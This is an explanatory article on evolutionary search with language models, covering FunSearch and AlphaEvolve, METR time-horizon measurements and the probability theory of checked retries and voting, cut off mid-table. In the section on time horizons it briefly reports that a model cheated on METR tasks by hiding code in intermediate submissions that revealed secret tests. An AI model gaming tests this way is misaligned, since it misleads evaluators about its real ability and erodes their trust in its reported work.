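# Evolutionary search with language models as a substitute for long-horizon reasoning in research

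## Long research tasks and the proposal to replace them with search

Evolutionary search with language models finds algorithms and mathematical constructions by trial and selection. A language model writes a program, a second program runs and scores it, and the best programs so far go back to the model as material for the next attempt. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), and both improved on the best solutions people had found to some open problems.

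A mathematician or an engineer might reach such a result by working on one problem for months, keeping track of what failed and changing plans. AI systems have been weak at such sustained work. Evolutionary search seems not to need it, since it consists of many short requests to a model, each of which starts afresh. The proposal is that search might replace the sustained work, so automated research would not have to wait for an AI that can do it.

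### Calls, agents and long tasks

In a language-model call, a program sends the model a text (the prompt) and the model returns a text. The model retains nothing from the exchange, so for the next call to build on it, something outside the model has to copy the earlier text into the new prompt.

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs code and corrects itself over many steps in one session. The software around the model gives it tools, adds the result of each action to the prompt and stops the session at a time or text limit. An agent can therefore detect a crash in its code and fix it, which a single model call cannot do. But what it has learned about the job is kept in the session record, and an early mistake can spoil much of what follows.

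Long-horizon coherence is the ability of one agent to keep its goal, plan and knowledge consistent over days or weeks of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, started measuring agents by the length of the tasks they can finish because this ability looked like the bottleneck. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often had the skill and knowledge for each step but struggled to string the steps together. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

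Continual learning is the ability to get better at a job by doing it and to keep the improvement. People do this without trying, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it later loses what it worked out on a job unless it is given written notes. It is hard to say how much this holds models back, but familiarity with a project clearly helps people a lot. METR compares its tasks to the work of a new hire or a freelance contractor, and warns that a model that can do eight hours of such work cannot necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers who set METR's times.

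Research needs these two abilities more than other work does, mostly because so much of it consists of dead ends. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. METR estimated that each one-percent speedup took about 16 hours of human labor, or $2,500. It then had six AI models try to improve an already well-optimized version, with up to $10,000 each to spend. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The AI models were more cost-effective than humans only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model.

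Agents fall behind as budgets grow, perhaps because they fail to accumulate understanding or because they have fewer good ideas. The contest's maintainer did find many of their ideas unoriginal, but the speedrun results don't establish which explanation is right. Still, the first explanation is widespread enough to shape official assessments. When METR (2026) judged in September whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, it relied mainly on the model's performance on difficult, long-horizon tasks.

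### How long a task current models can finish

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks in its suite and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

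The horizon has grown quickly. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimate of "at least 16 hours". In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, though it later corrected a statistical error that had affected its measurements.

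The recent values are uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview it runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite are as long as 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR marks any value above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests.

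*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, introduces a newer suite with some tasks that take people far longer than earlier ones and others that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, gives the main result in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. So an argument for search that assumes agents lose track of a task after an hour or two is out of date, at least for tasks like METR's.

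Those tasks may not closely resemble research. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% bar because success half the time has little to do with reliability. The choice of bar makes a large difference, since the horizon of Mythos Preview drops to 4 hours at 80% success. A deeper complaint concerns the scoring. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's admission that a program can score every task in the original suite, which tends to make the tasks less open-ended and leaves less room for value judgments.

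METR's November suite includes some tasks of the missing kind, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. However, according to the same article, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

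Figures from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the rates were 23% and 13%. The October rates roughly imply a 50% horizon of a couple of hours for OpenAI's own research work, compared with a work week on METR's suite. Naam prefers the 80% horizon, which he estimates at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and neither figure is directly comparable with METR's, because METR's human times come from people new to the task. But the gap is probably too wide for differences in definition alone to explain. Even so, OpenAI's success rates at least doubled between March and October.

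### Search in place of a long effort

Bin packing was one of the first problems on which Google DeepMind tried FunSearch. Items of different sizes arrive one after another and must be packed into as few bins as possible. People normally use rules of thumb, such as putting each item into the fullest bin that still has room. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) describe in *FunSearch* how the system looks for a better rule. The user supplies a simple starting program and a procedure for scoring programs. The system picks some programs from its pool and shows them to a language model, which writes new ones. The system then runs and scores the new programs, adds the best to the pool, and repeats the cycle. On bin packing, it found a rule that needed fewer bins than the established ones.

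Each program the model proposes is a candidate. The evaluator is the program that runs a candidate and returns a score without human involvement (here, by counting bins). The population is the stored set of scored candidates used to build the next prompts. AlphaEvolve keeps this scheme but lets several models edit an algorithm's code directly, with feedback from one or more evaluators (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

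Each call to the language model only has to read a few programs and suggest a variation. It needs no long-term plan, and it doesn't need to know how the search has gone so far, since the population holds the progress. It doesn't have to judge its own work either, because the evaluator does that and the search discards worthless candidates. Marcus's point about reliability is therefore much weaker here. A model that improves on the current best program only once in a thousand attempts may still work well in a search, if each attempt takes little compute and the evaluator recognizes the one that worked.

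By METR's definition, a task is long only if nobody can split it into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour math problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them in parallel. Evolutionary search falls somewhere between these cases. Its calls are short and many can run at once, but later calls start from what earlier ones found. The proposal assumes that a long task can be divided this way, provided that the scored programs carry forward everything the later steps need.

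Search may not be able to replace long research tasks that depend on learning from failure. A researcher who has failed at something for a week often knows why it failed, and this shapes the next attempt. FunSearch discards its unsuccessful programs, along with the reasons they failed. That seems harmless for bin packing, but it looks like a serious loss for the debugging task in METR's example, where each new problem makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

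Repeating runs would not be enough either. METR reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again and keeping whatever passes a check would help with the mixed cases, but not with the tasks on which every run fails, unless each run can improve on what a failed one produced. That requires an evaluator that scores a slightly better failure higher than a worse one, which counting bins does but a pass-or-fail test does not.

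### Three claims inside the proposal

The proposal that search can replace long reasoning is really several claims, and one can accept some of them without the others:

1. Where a good evaluator exists, many short calls can reach results that would otherwise take long reasoning.
2. On such problems, longer reasoning adds nothing to what the search achieves.
3. Problems with such evaluators make up enough of research to automate it.

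The claim about reaching results is the most modest, and it has had some support from the start. FunSearch found the largest known cap sets in some settings (a cap set is a collection of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line). Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. But people outside the automated search were also reasoning about it as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the result to credit to them. Fawzi and Romera Paredes recount that the team noticed symmetries in the code of high-scoring programs, used them to reformulate the problem, and got better solutions from the next round.

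The claim that longer reasoning adds nothing is much stronger, and no list of successful searches could establish it, because longer reasoning might make the search more efficient. A model that thinks for an hour before proposing a candidate might need a hundredth as many attempts. An agent that studies the problem first might find a formulation that makes the search easy or unnecessary. A test of the claim would have to give both approaches the same evaluator and budget and compare their results.

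How much of research search could replace depends more on the nature of research than on search itself. Peran, Hobor and colleagues survey the field in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) and find its successes concentrated on problems with fast, reliable evaluation, such as packing, routing and scheduling. They regard the approach as untested on problems where evaluation is expensive or noisy. Automating research is also harder than speeding it up. METR estimated in early November that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at close to twice its earlier pace (the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3), mostly thanks to AI. But staff told METR that the research advances mainly with AI assisting people, not contributing fully autonomously, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

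Existing time-horizon figures give little support to the idea that long-running agents will handle the problems that search cannot. A program could score every task in METR's original suite, so the measured growth from minutes to 16 hours took place entirely on problems that already had an evaluator, even if it often returned only pass or fail. Agents and evolutionary search have so far succeeded on largely the same kinds of problems, and there is little evidence that either works where nobody can write an evaluator.

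## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

Both systems start from an evaluator and a working program written by a person, with part of the program left for the model to improve. In FunSearch that part is one short function, while in AlphaEvolve it can be most of the program. This difference matters for judging whether search replaces long reasoning, because the search does not have to do the reasoning that a person has already done in writing the evaluator and program.

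### A cap set from a priority function

A cap set is a set of points in which no three different points add up to zero. Each point has n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and addition works coordinate by coordinate, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Geometrically, no three points lie on a line, if lines that leave the grid on one side come back in on the other. The largest cap sets in two dimensions have four points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) to this set would break the rule, because (0,1), (1,0) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which counts as (0,0).

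The problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the number of possibilities at around 3^1600, far too many to try. But a proposed set is easy to check. Any two points have exactly one third point that completes their line, so a program can compute that point for every pair and check that it is not in the set. A set of 512 points has about 131,000 pairs.

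FunSearch does not ask the model for a list of points. The user writes a skeleton, a program that stays fixed throughout the search and builds the set one point at a time:

```
give every point a priority
go through the points from highest priority to lowest:
    add the point unless it completes a line
    with two points already in the set
return the number of points in the set
```

FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns the priorities, which takes one point and the dimension and returns a number. The starting version returns zero for every point, so all points tie and the skeleton takes them in numerical order. The result is the set of all points without a 2, which has 256 members in eight dimensions. The largest set known before FunSearch had 496, and the best evolved function produced 512. That function gives higher priority to points without zeros, especially those in which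 certain pairs of coordinates, counted from opposite ends, match. The skeleton accepts 128 of these, then 256 points with four zeros, and finally 128 with three.

The evolved function has no information about which points are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such simple functions worked so well, and giving the function that information did not improve their results. The skeleton handles every interaction between points, so the model only has to find a good ranking of single points. A person had to recognize that the problem could be divided this way.

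The evaluator scores a candidate by running the skeleton with it in the dimensions of interest and returning the size of the set, or the average size if there are several dimensions. On this problem, it allows 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. FunSearch discards any program that crashes, exceeds these limits or produces an invalid set.

Searching for a function has an advantage over searching for the points directly, because a few lines of code can describe an enormous object if it is regular. One set that FunSearch built for a related problem has more than 200,000 members. The method also favors regular objects. On another version of that problem, all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one, although fewer than 1% of complete sets have that symmetry. This bias helps where the best solutions are regular, as many in mathematics are, and probably hurts elsewhere.

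### Prompts and islands

A FunSearch prompt contains little more than two earlier priority functions. The lower-scoring one comes first as version 0, and the other follows as version 1. The prompt ends with the header of version 2 and a note describing it as an improvement on version 1. Codey, a Google model for writing code, then completes version 2. The prompt leaves out the skeleton, the evaluator and the scores, so only the order of the two functions indicates which did better. FunSearch generates four completions of each prompt and sends them all to the evaluators.

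FunSearch stores valid programs in a database divided into ten separate populations, called islands, which each start with a copy of the user's initial function. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and FunSearch adds the valid new programs to that island. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen remaining island. An island's search can get stuck when small changes to its programs no longer lead to better ones. The resets end such searches and free their computing time for more promising ones.

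Within an island, FunSearch groups the programs that have identical scores on every test input. It then draws group i, with average score s_i, with probability

p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

The temperature T controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. It starts at 0.1, falls toward zero as programs accumulate, and resets to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. If the scores are raw set sizes, a group that scores one point higher than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn, even when T is at its highest. So an island works almost entirely from its current best programs, and most of the variety has to come from keeping the islands separate and from the randomness of the model's output. Once a group is drawn, FunSearch favors its shorter programs.

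Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on the search for a large admissible set, which is a recipe for combining small cap sets into big ones. The complete system found a full-size set in two of five runs. With one earlier function in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded in one of five. It never succeeded with a single island, without the skeleton, or without evolution (when every prompt contained only the user's initial function). Five runs are too few for these differences in success rate to be strong evidence. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and by that measure the skeleton and evolution mattered most.

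Romera-Paredes and colleagues also tried replacing Codey, the language model. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, did slightly worse. Random edits from a hand-made list did much worse and stopped improving, even after more than 50 million programs, although the team had used good solutions to tune the list. The model evidently contributes something that random editing lacks. The team regards it as a source of varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea, and doesn't credit it with much understanding of the problem.

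FunSearch needs a great many calls to the language model because each is expected to contribute little. Each published result took on the order of a million programs, and only 4 of 140 runs on the eight-dimensional cap set problem found a cap set of size 512. Even so, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that an experiment with two million programs would take two days and cost only $800 to $1,400.

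### Edits to a whole program

An AlphaEvolve user marks the parts of a program that may change by putting a comment line before and after each block. The blocks can be in any programming language and can total hundreds of lines. The unmarked code is the skeleton. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, a program trains an image classifier. The marked blocks contain the neural network and the range of training settings to try, and the evaluator is outside them.

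AlphaEvolve's prompt contains much more than FunSearch's. It includes the current program, several earlier ones with their scores, and instructions for proposing changes. Users can add equations, advice or whole papers, and AlphaEvolve can include the results of running a program. A language model also writes some of the instructions, which evolve in a separate database as the programs do.

The model replies with edits, each made up of a passage from the current program and its replacement. A small change to a long file therefore takes only a few lines. In the classifier example, the model explains in a short paragraph that the network is simple and could benefit from more capacity. It then replaces the network's three blocks with six and switches to a different training algorithm. For short programs, users can have the model rewrite the code in full.

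AlphaEvolve uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is fast, to generate most of its suggestions, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is slower but more capable, to generate occasional better ones.

AlphaEvolve can use slow evaluations partly because it runs them in stages. A new program first runs on a small or easy test, and moves to harder ones only if it does well enough. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, to evaluate a single candidate. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, and AlphaEvolve treats the grade as one more score.

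The evaluator may return several scores. According to Novikov and colleagues, this often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that excel by different measures tend to work differently, which makes the prompts more varied. A second score can also register progress that the main one misses. In their search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the goal is to use as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. The evaluator runs each candidate from many random starting points and returns the lowest count reached and the share of starts that reached it. The count falls rarely and only in whole steps, but the share can rise while the count stays the same, so the search can still favor better programs.

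Novikov and colleagues describe the program database only in outline. The database combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older method that sorts solutions into many categories and keeps the best one in each. A program can therefore stay in the database if it is the best in its category, even if programs in other categories score higher.

### What the evaluator checks when AlphaEvolve packs circles

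One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate has to produce 26 triples (x, y, r), which give the center and radius of each circle. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square:

r ≤ x ≤ 1 − r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 − r

Then, for each of the 325 pairs of circles, the evaluator checks that the distance between the centers is at least the sum of the two radii. If all the checks succeed, it returns the sum of the 26 radii. Otherwise, it rejects the candidate. Computers round numbers, so whoever writes the evaluator must decide how much apparent overlap to tolerate.

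An obvious first attempt puts 25 circles of radius 0.1 in five rows of five and the 26th in a gap between four of them. The gap fits a circle with a radius of about 0.041, which makes the score 2.541. AlphaEvolve's best packing scores about 2.636. The evaluator runs in a fraction of a second, and it can be written without knowing what a good packing looks like. It also registers small improvements, since increasing one circle's radius by 0.001 raises the score by 0.001.

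### Search mode and generalizer mode

For the circle problem, the evolving text could be the 78 numbers themselves, a function that calculates them, or a program that searches for them. Novikov and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the problem. They suspect that a function is best when the solution is highly symmetric, because the function can then be short, as a FunSearch priority function can. When the solution is less symmetric, they suspect that a search program is best.

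*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "search mode" in which each candidate is a program that searches for constructions within a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds. The program's score is that of the best construction it finds. Georgiev and colleagues used search mode as their standard method when they wanted a good construction and did not need to understand how the program found it. A model call takes far more computation than checking one construction, so a method that makes a call for every construction can do worse than an ordinary search that tries millions. In search mode, one call can produce a program that tries millions without further calls.

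Each search program receives the best construction found so far and has to improve it. Early in a run, successful programs tend to search broadly, while later ones make fine adjustments to an already good construction. The final result often comes from a series of specialized programs, each continuing from where another stopped, so running only the last program from a random start might not reproduce it.

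In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write a program that solves the problem for every size n, and the evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. The aim is for the model to find a pattern in the solutions for small n and turn it into a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues found this harder than search mode, but it gave some of their most interesting results. The score covers only the sizes the evaluator tries, so a rule for all n still needs a separate proof. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, Google's reasoning system Deep Think supplied the proof, and another system, AlphaProof, put it into a form that a computer can verify.

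Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem took them up to a few hours on average, whereas a mathematician might spend months on such a problem. But they were experts, including the mathematician Terence Tao, and they had chosen problems that suit the method. Even so, AlphaEvolve sometimes did poorly when the score did not improve smoothly from one candidate to the next.

### Which parts of AlphaEvolve matter

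Novikov and colleagues report ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, on two problems. For matrix multiplication, they tried AlphaEvolve with these changes:

- no evolution, so that every prompt starts from the same initial program
- no added information about the problem in the prompt
- no evolving instructions
- edits to only one part of the program, the formula that measures its error
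- a single small model in place of the mixture

For the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, the AlphaEvolve paper's tests removed only evolution and the information added to the prompt. The paper reports that every part removed had contributed significantly. Its curves, averaged over three runs per setting, show that building on earlier programs works better than starting afresh each time, but not that the database has to be so elaborate, because no variant replaced it with a simpler procedure.

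Georgiev and colleagues compared models and amounts of parallel work on an autocorrelation inequality, a question about functions for which candidates are quick to score. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per unit of text. Using the cheap model in many runs was therefore the cheapest way to beat the published result, at a total cost of a few dollars. On a harder problem, though, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap ones, perhaps because the weaker models' suggestions added variety.

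With 20 parallel threads, AlphaEvolve passed the published result much faster than with two, but it needed more model calls in total to get there. This is probably because the threads share their best constructions, so later calls have better material to build on, while calls running at the same time cannot yet use each other's results. Some of a search's progress therefore depends on making calls one after another.

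### Fewer calls with more in each

Novikov and colleagues compare the typical use of the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Model calls | Millions | Thousands can be enough |
| Time to evaluate a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines in parallel |
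| Stronger models | No benefit | Clear benefit |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, results, background and instructions |
| Scores | One | One or several |

The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since nearly everything changed at once. The claim that FunSearch does not benefit from larger models also has little published evidence, because the original tests compared Codey with only one other language model. The claim is still plausible, because a stronger model has much less room to improve a 15-line function that ranks points than a file of several hundred lines.

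AlphaEvolve makes thousands of model calls where FunSearch makes millions, but it does not necessarily use less computing overall. In the experiment that Romera-Paredes and colleagues priced, 160 evaluators ran for two days to score two million programs, or about 14 seconds of processor time per program. A thousand AlphaEvolve candidates at 100 hours each would use 13 times as much evaluation time. AlphaEvolve needs fewer model calls because each call does more and, in search mode, ordinary programs do much of the exploration. Each call is still short compared with a research project, but writing a good search program takes more thought than suggesting a variation on a ranking rule. AlphaEvolve's results are therefore weaker evidence than FunSearch's that a model can succeed without much reasoning.

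### What passes from one call to the next

In FunSearch, each prompt to the language model contains the code of two earlier functions, ordered by score. AlphaEvolve adds the scores themselves, program output, background material and evolving instructions, and in search mode it also passes on the best construction found so far. Some reasons are preserved as comments in the code. For instance, the evolved program for matrix multiplication contains a comment explaining that it adds noise to help with exploration, and any later prompt that includes the program also includes that comment. The explanation that a model writes before its edits may not be stored, since Novikov and colleagues describe a database of programs with their scores and outputs but do not mention storing explanations.

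FunSearch deletes invalid programs. Most valid but poor programs stay in the database until a reset but almost never appear in a prompt. Because later prompts leave out most failures, the model can propose the same bad idea hundreds of times. This repetition hardly matters when a test takes 14 seconds, but it wastes a lot of time when a test takes 100 hours.

Neither system has a built-in way for one language model call to pass a plan to the next. If a change helps only in combination with two others, and a single edit does not make all three, the incomplete program has to survive on its own score until later edits add the rest. Long sequences of changes are still possible. For example, the program that found AlphaEvolve's best method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices came from 15 successive mutations. But a researcher can knowingly make a program worse for a week to allow a later improvement,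 while in these systems a program that has been made worse survives only by luck or because the database protects unusual candidates.

The understanding of why a program works is also lost unless people recover it. After FunSearch found the cap set of 512 points, Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the first 128 points had no zeros. They studied the evolved function to see why it ranked those points first, and worked out an explicit description of the whole set. They also noticed a symmetry in the code for admissible sets, but this affected later calls to the language model only because they wrote a new skeleton that restricted the search to symmetric sets.

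## Theory: when checked selection can replace a long chain of correct steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.99. If nothing checks the steps and a single mistake ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 1,000 steps, the probability falls to about 1 in 23,000. In general, a task with n steps succeeds with probability p^n, where p is the probability of getting each step right.

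Now suppose a program checks every step, and the model repeats a failed step until it passes. Each step takes 1/p calls on average, so the whole task takes n/p and always succeeds. That is about 101 calls for 100 steps and 1,010 for 1,000. Checking only the finished result is much less useful, because each failure means starting again from the first step. The task then takes n/p^n calls on average, which is about 273 for 100 steps and 23 million for 1,000.

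The derivation makes these assumptions:

- Errors are independent, so a retry is as likely to succeed as the first try.
- The check is perfect. It passes every right step and no wrong ones.
- The check can score each step separately.

It also assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, which is usually true in evolutionary search.

Independence matters because a model can have a high average success rate even if it never gets one of the steps right. A model that always gets 99 steps right and always gets the last one wrong has an average of 0.99, but it will never finish. If it gets the last step right once in 100 tries, it needs about 199 calls. Retrying therefore works well on hard steps, as long as the model has some chance of getting them right.

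### How success falls as tasks get longer

AI agents may behave much like the unchecked chain, as Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute a task would take a human. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and METR's 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of less than a minute. This curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took this fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

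A constant failure rate did not fit the data perfectly. It makes the 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found it to be between a sixth and a quarter as long. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), that lets the failure rate change during a task, where t is the time the task takes a human. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is below 1. He estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton's estimates convinced Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail as they proceed.

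That conclusion may also be wrong, because the curve compares different tasks. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy, 30% of attempts fail in the first hour. Most surviving attempts are on easy tasks, so only 24% of the survivors fail in the second hour. The overall failure rate drops even though the rate within each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual horizon curves cannot rule out even a failure rate that rises within tasks.

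Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations and found no evidence that the rate falls within a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises. This rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, for example that a long task is like a short one continued.

Studies that count steps give more direct evidence. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested models on tasks of varying length and found that p^n described the decline best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, accuracy stayed nearly constant or perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. The decline still affects recent models. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed each segment of a task about 88% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74%. Over six segments, their pass rates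 fell to 47% and 16%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail on long tasks even when they don't have to plan or supply knowledge. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns.

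If accuracy per step were a constant p, the chance of an error-free run would fall to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For s = 0.5, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so a small gain per step can make a task ten times longer feasible. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. They edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of errors, and models made more new mistakes when the record contained more errors. Removing the history reduced the problem, which supports using short calls that start without it.

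This point is weaker for models that reason before answering. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected by errors in the record. In 2025, when Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, or about one error in 10,000 steps. Execution errors are becoming a poor reason to prefer search to one long chain of reasoning, at least when the steps are this simple.

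### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split up a long task and used a small model without extended reasoning. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models had usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

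Each call to GPT-4.1 mini covered a single move. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, without a program to check whether the move was right. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often a sign of faulty reasoning.

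If a right answer with probability p competes with a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of roughly 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length. At that rate, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion, and all of a million moves are correct about 99.9% of the time. This takes little more than three calls per move. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method should remain practical for much longer tasks. In the actual run, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

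Voting works only if different calls make different mistakes. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice, although one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. Tasks with more shared errors would be harder. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for cases where some failures affect every attempt at once. If attempts fail 30% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, no number of attempts can bring the failure rate below 3%, even with a perfect checker.

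### From following a plan to finding one

The Hanoi result shows that short calls can replace a very long chain when someone supplies the plan. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight, and put the strategy in every prompt to test execution alone. The puzzle also suits the method unusually well, because the position of the disks contains all the information the next call needs. In research, however, people often don't know what the steps are until they have taken most of them. Meyerson and colleagues had some early success getting models to split up multiplication problems themselves, but they leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into such small steps.

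Voting is also a poor way to find a rare good idea. *Odds Law* (2026) explains that as the number of votes grows, the majority becomes almost certainly right if each vote is more likely right than wrong, and almost certainly wrong if the reverse is true. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting over several answers scored 56.7% on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 70.0% for a single model. The paper attributes the gap to problems on which most answers were wrong. When the answers are programs, several correct ones can also differ from each other and split the vote.

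With an evaluator, a search needs only one good candidate to succeed. If 1 in 1,000 candidates is good, then 1,000 tries give a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 5,000 tries give more than 99%. A vote among the same candidates would almost never pick the good one.

When steps differ in difficulty and each is checked before the next, the expected number of calls is the sum of 1/p over all the steps, where p is a step's chance of success. Take a task with 99 routine steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and one idea that the model has once in 1,000 tries. Starting over after every failure would take about 110,000 calls, while checking each step would take about 1,100, nearly all of them spent finding the idea. Checks can therefore save even more calls in discovery than in routine work, but they must test whether an answer is right, because agreement among calls is no longer a sign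 of correctness when the right idea is so rare.

### Scores that give no partial credit

In an evolutionary search, a step counts as right only if the new program scores better than the old one. Changes that help only in combination therefore take many attempts to find.

Suppose a program needs five changes, and the model proposes each one with probability 0.1. If each change raises the score by itself, the search can find and keep them one at a time, in about 5 × 10 = 50 tries. If the score rises only when all five are present, a single candidate must contain them all, which has probability 0.1^5 and takes about 100,000 tries. The following table adds two cases in between and also shows the results for a probability of 0.5.

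| When the score rises | Tries at probability 0.1 | Tries at probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| After each change | 50 | 10 |
| After two changes, two more, then the last | 210 | 10 |
| After three changes, then the other two | 1,100 | 12 |
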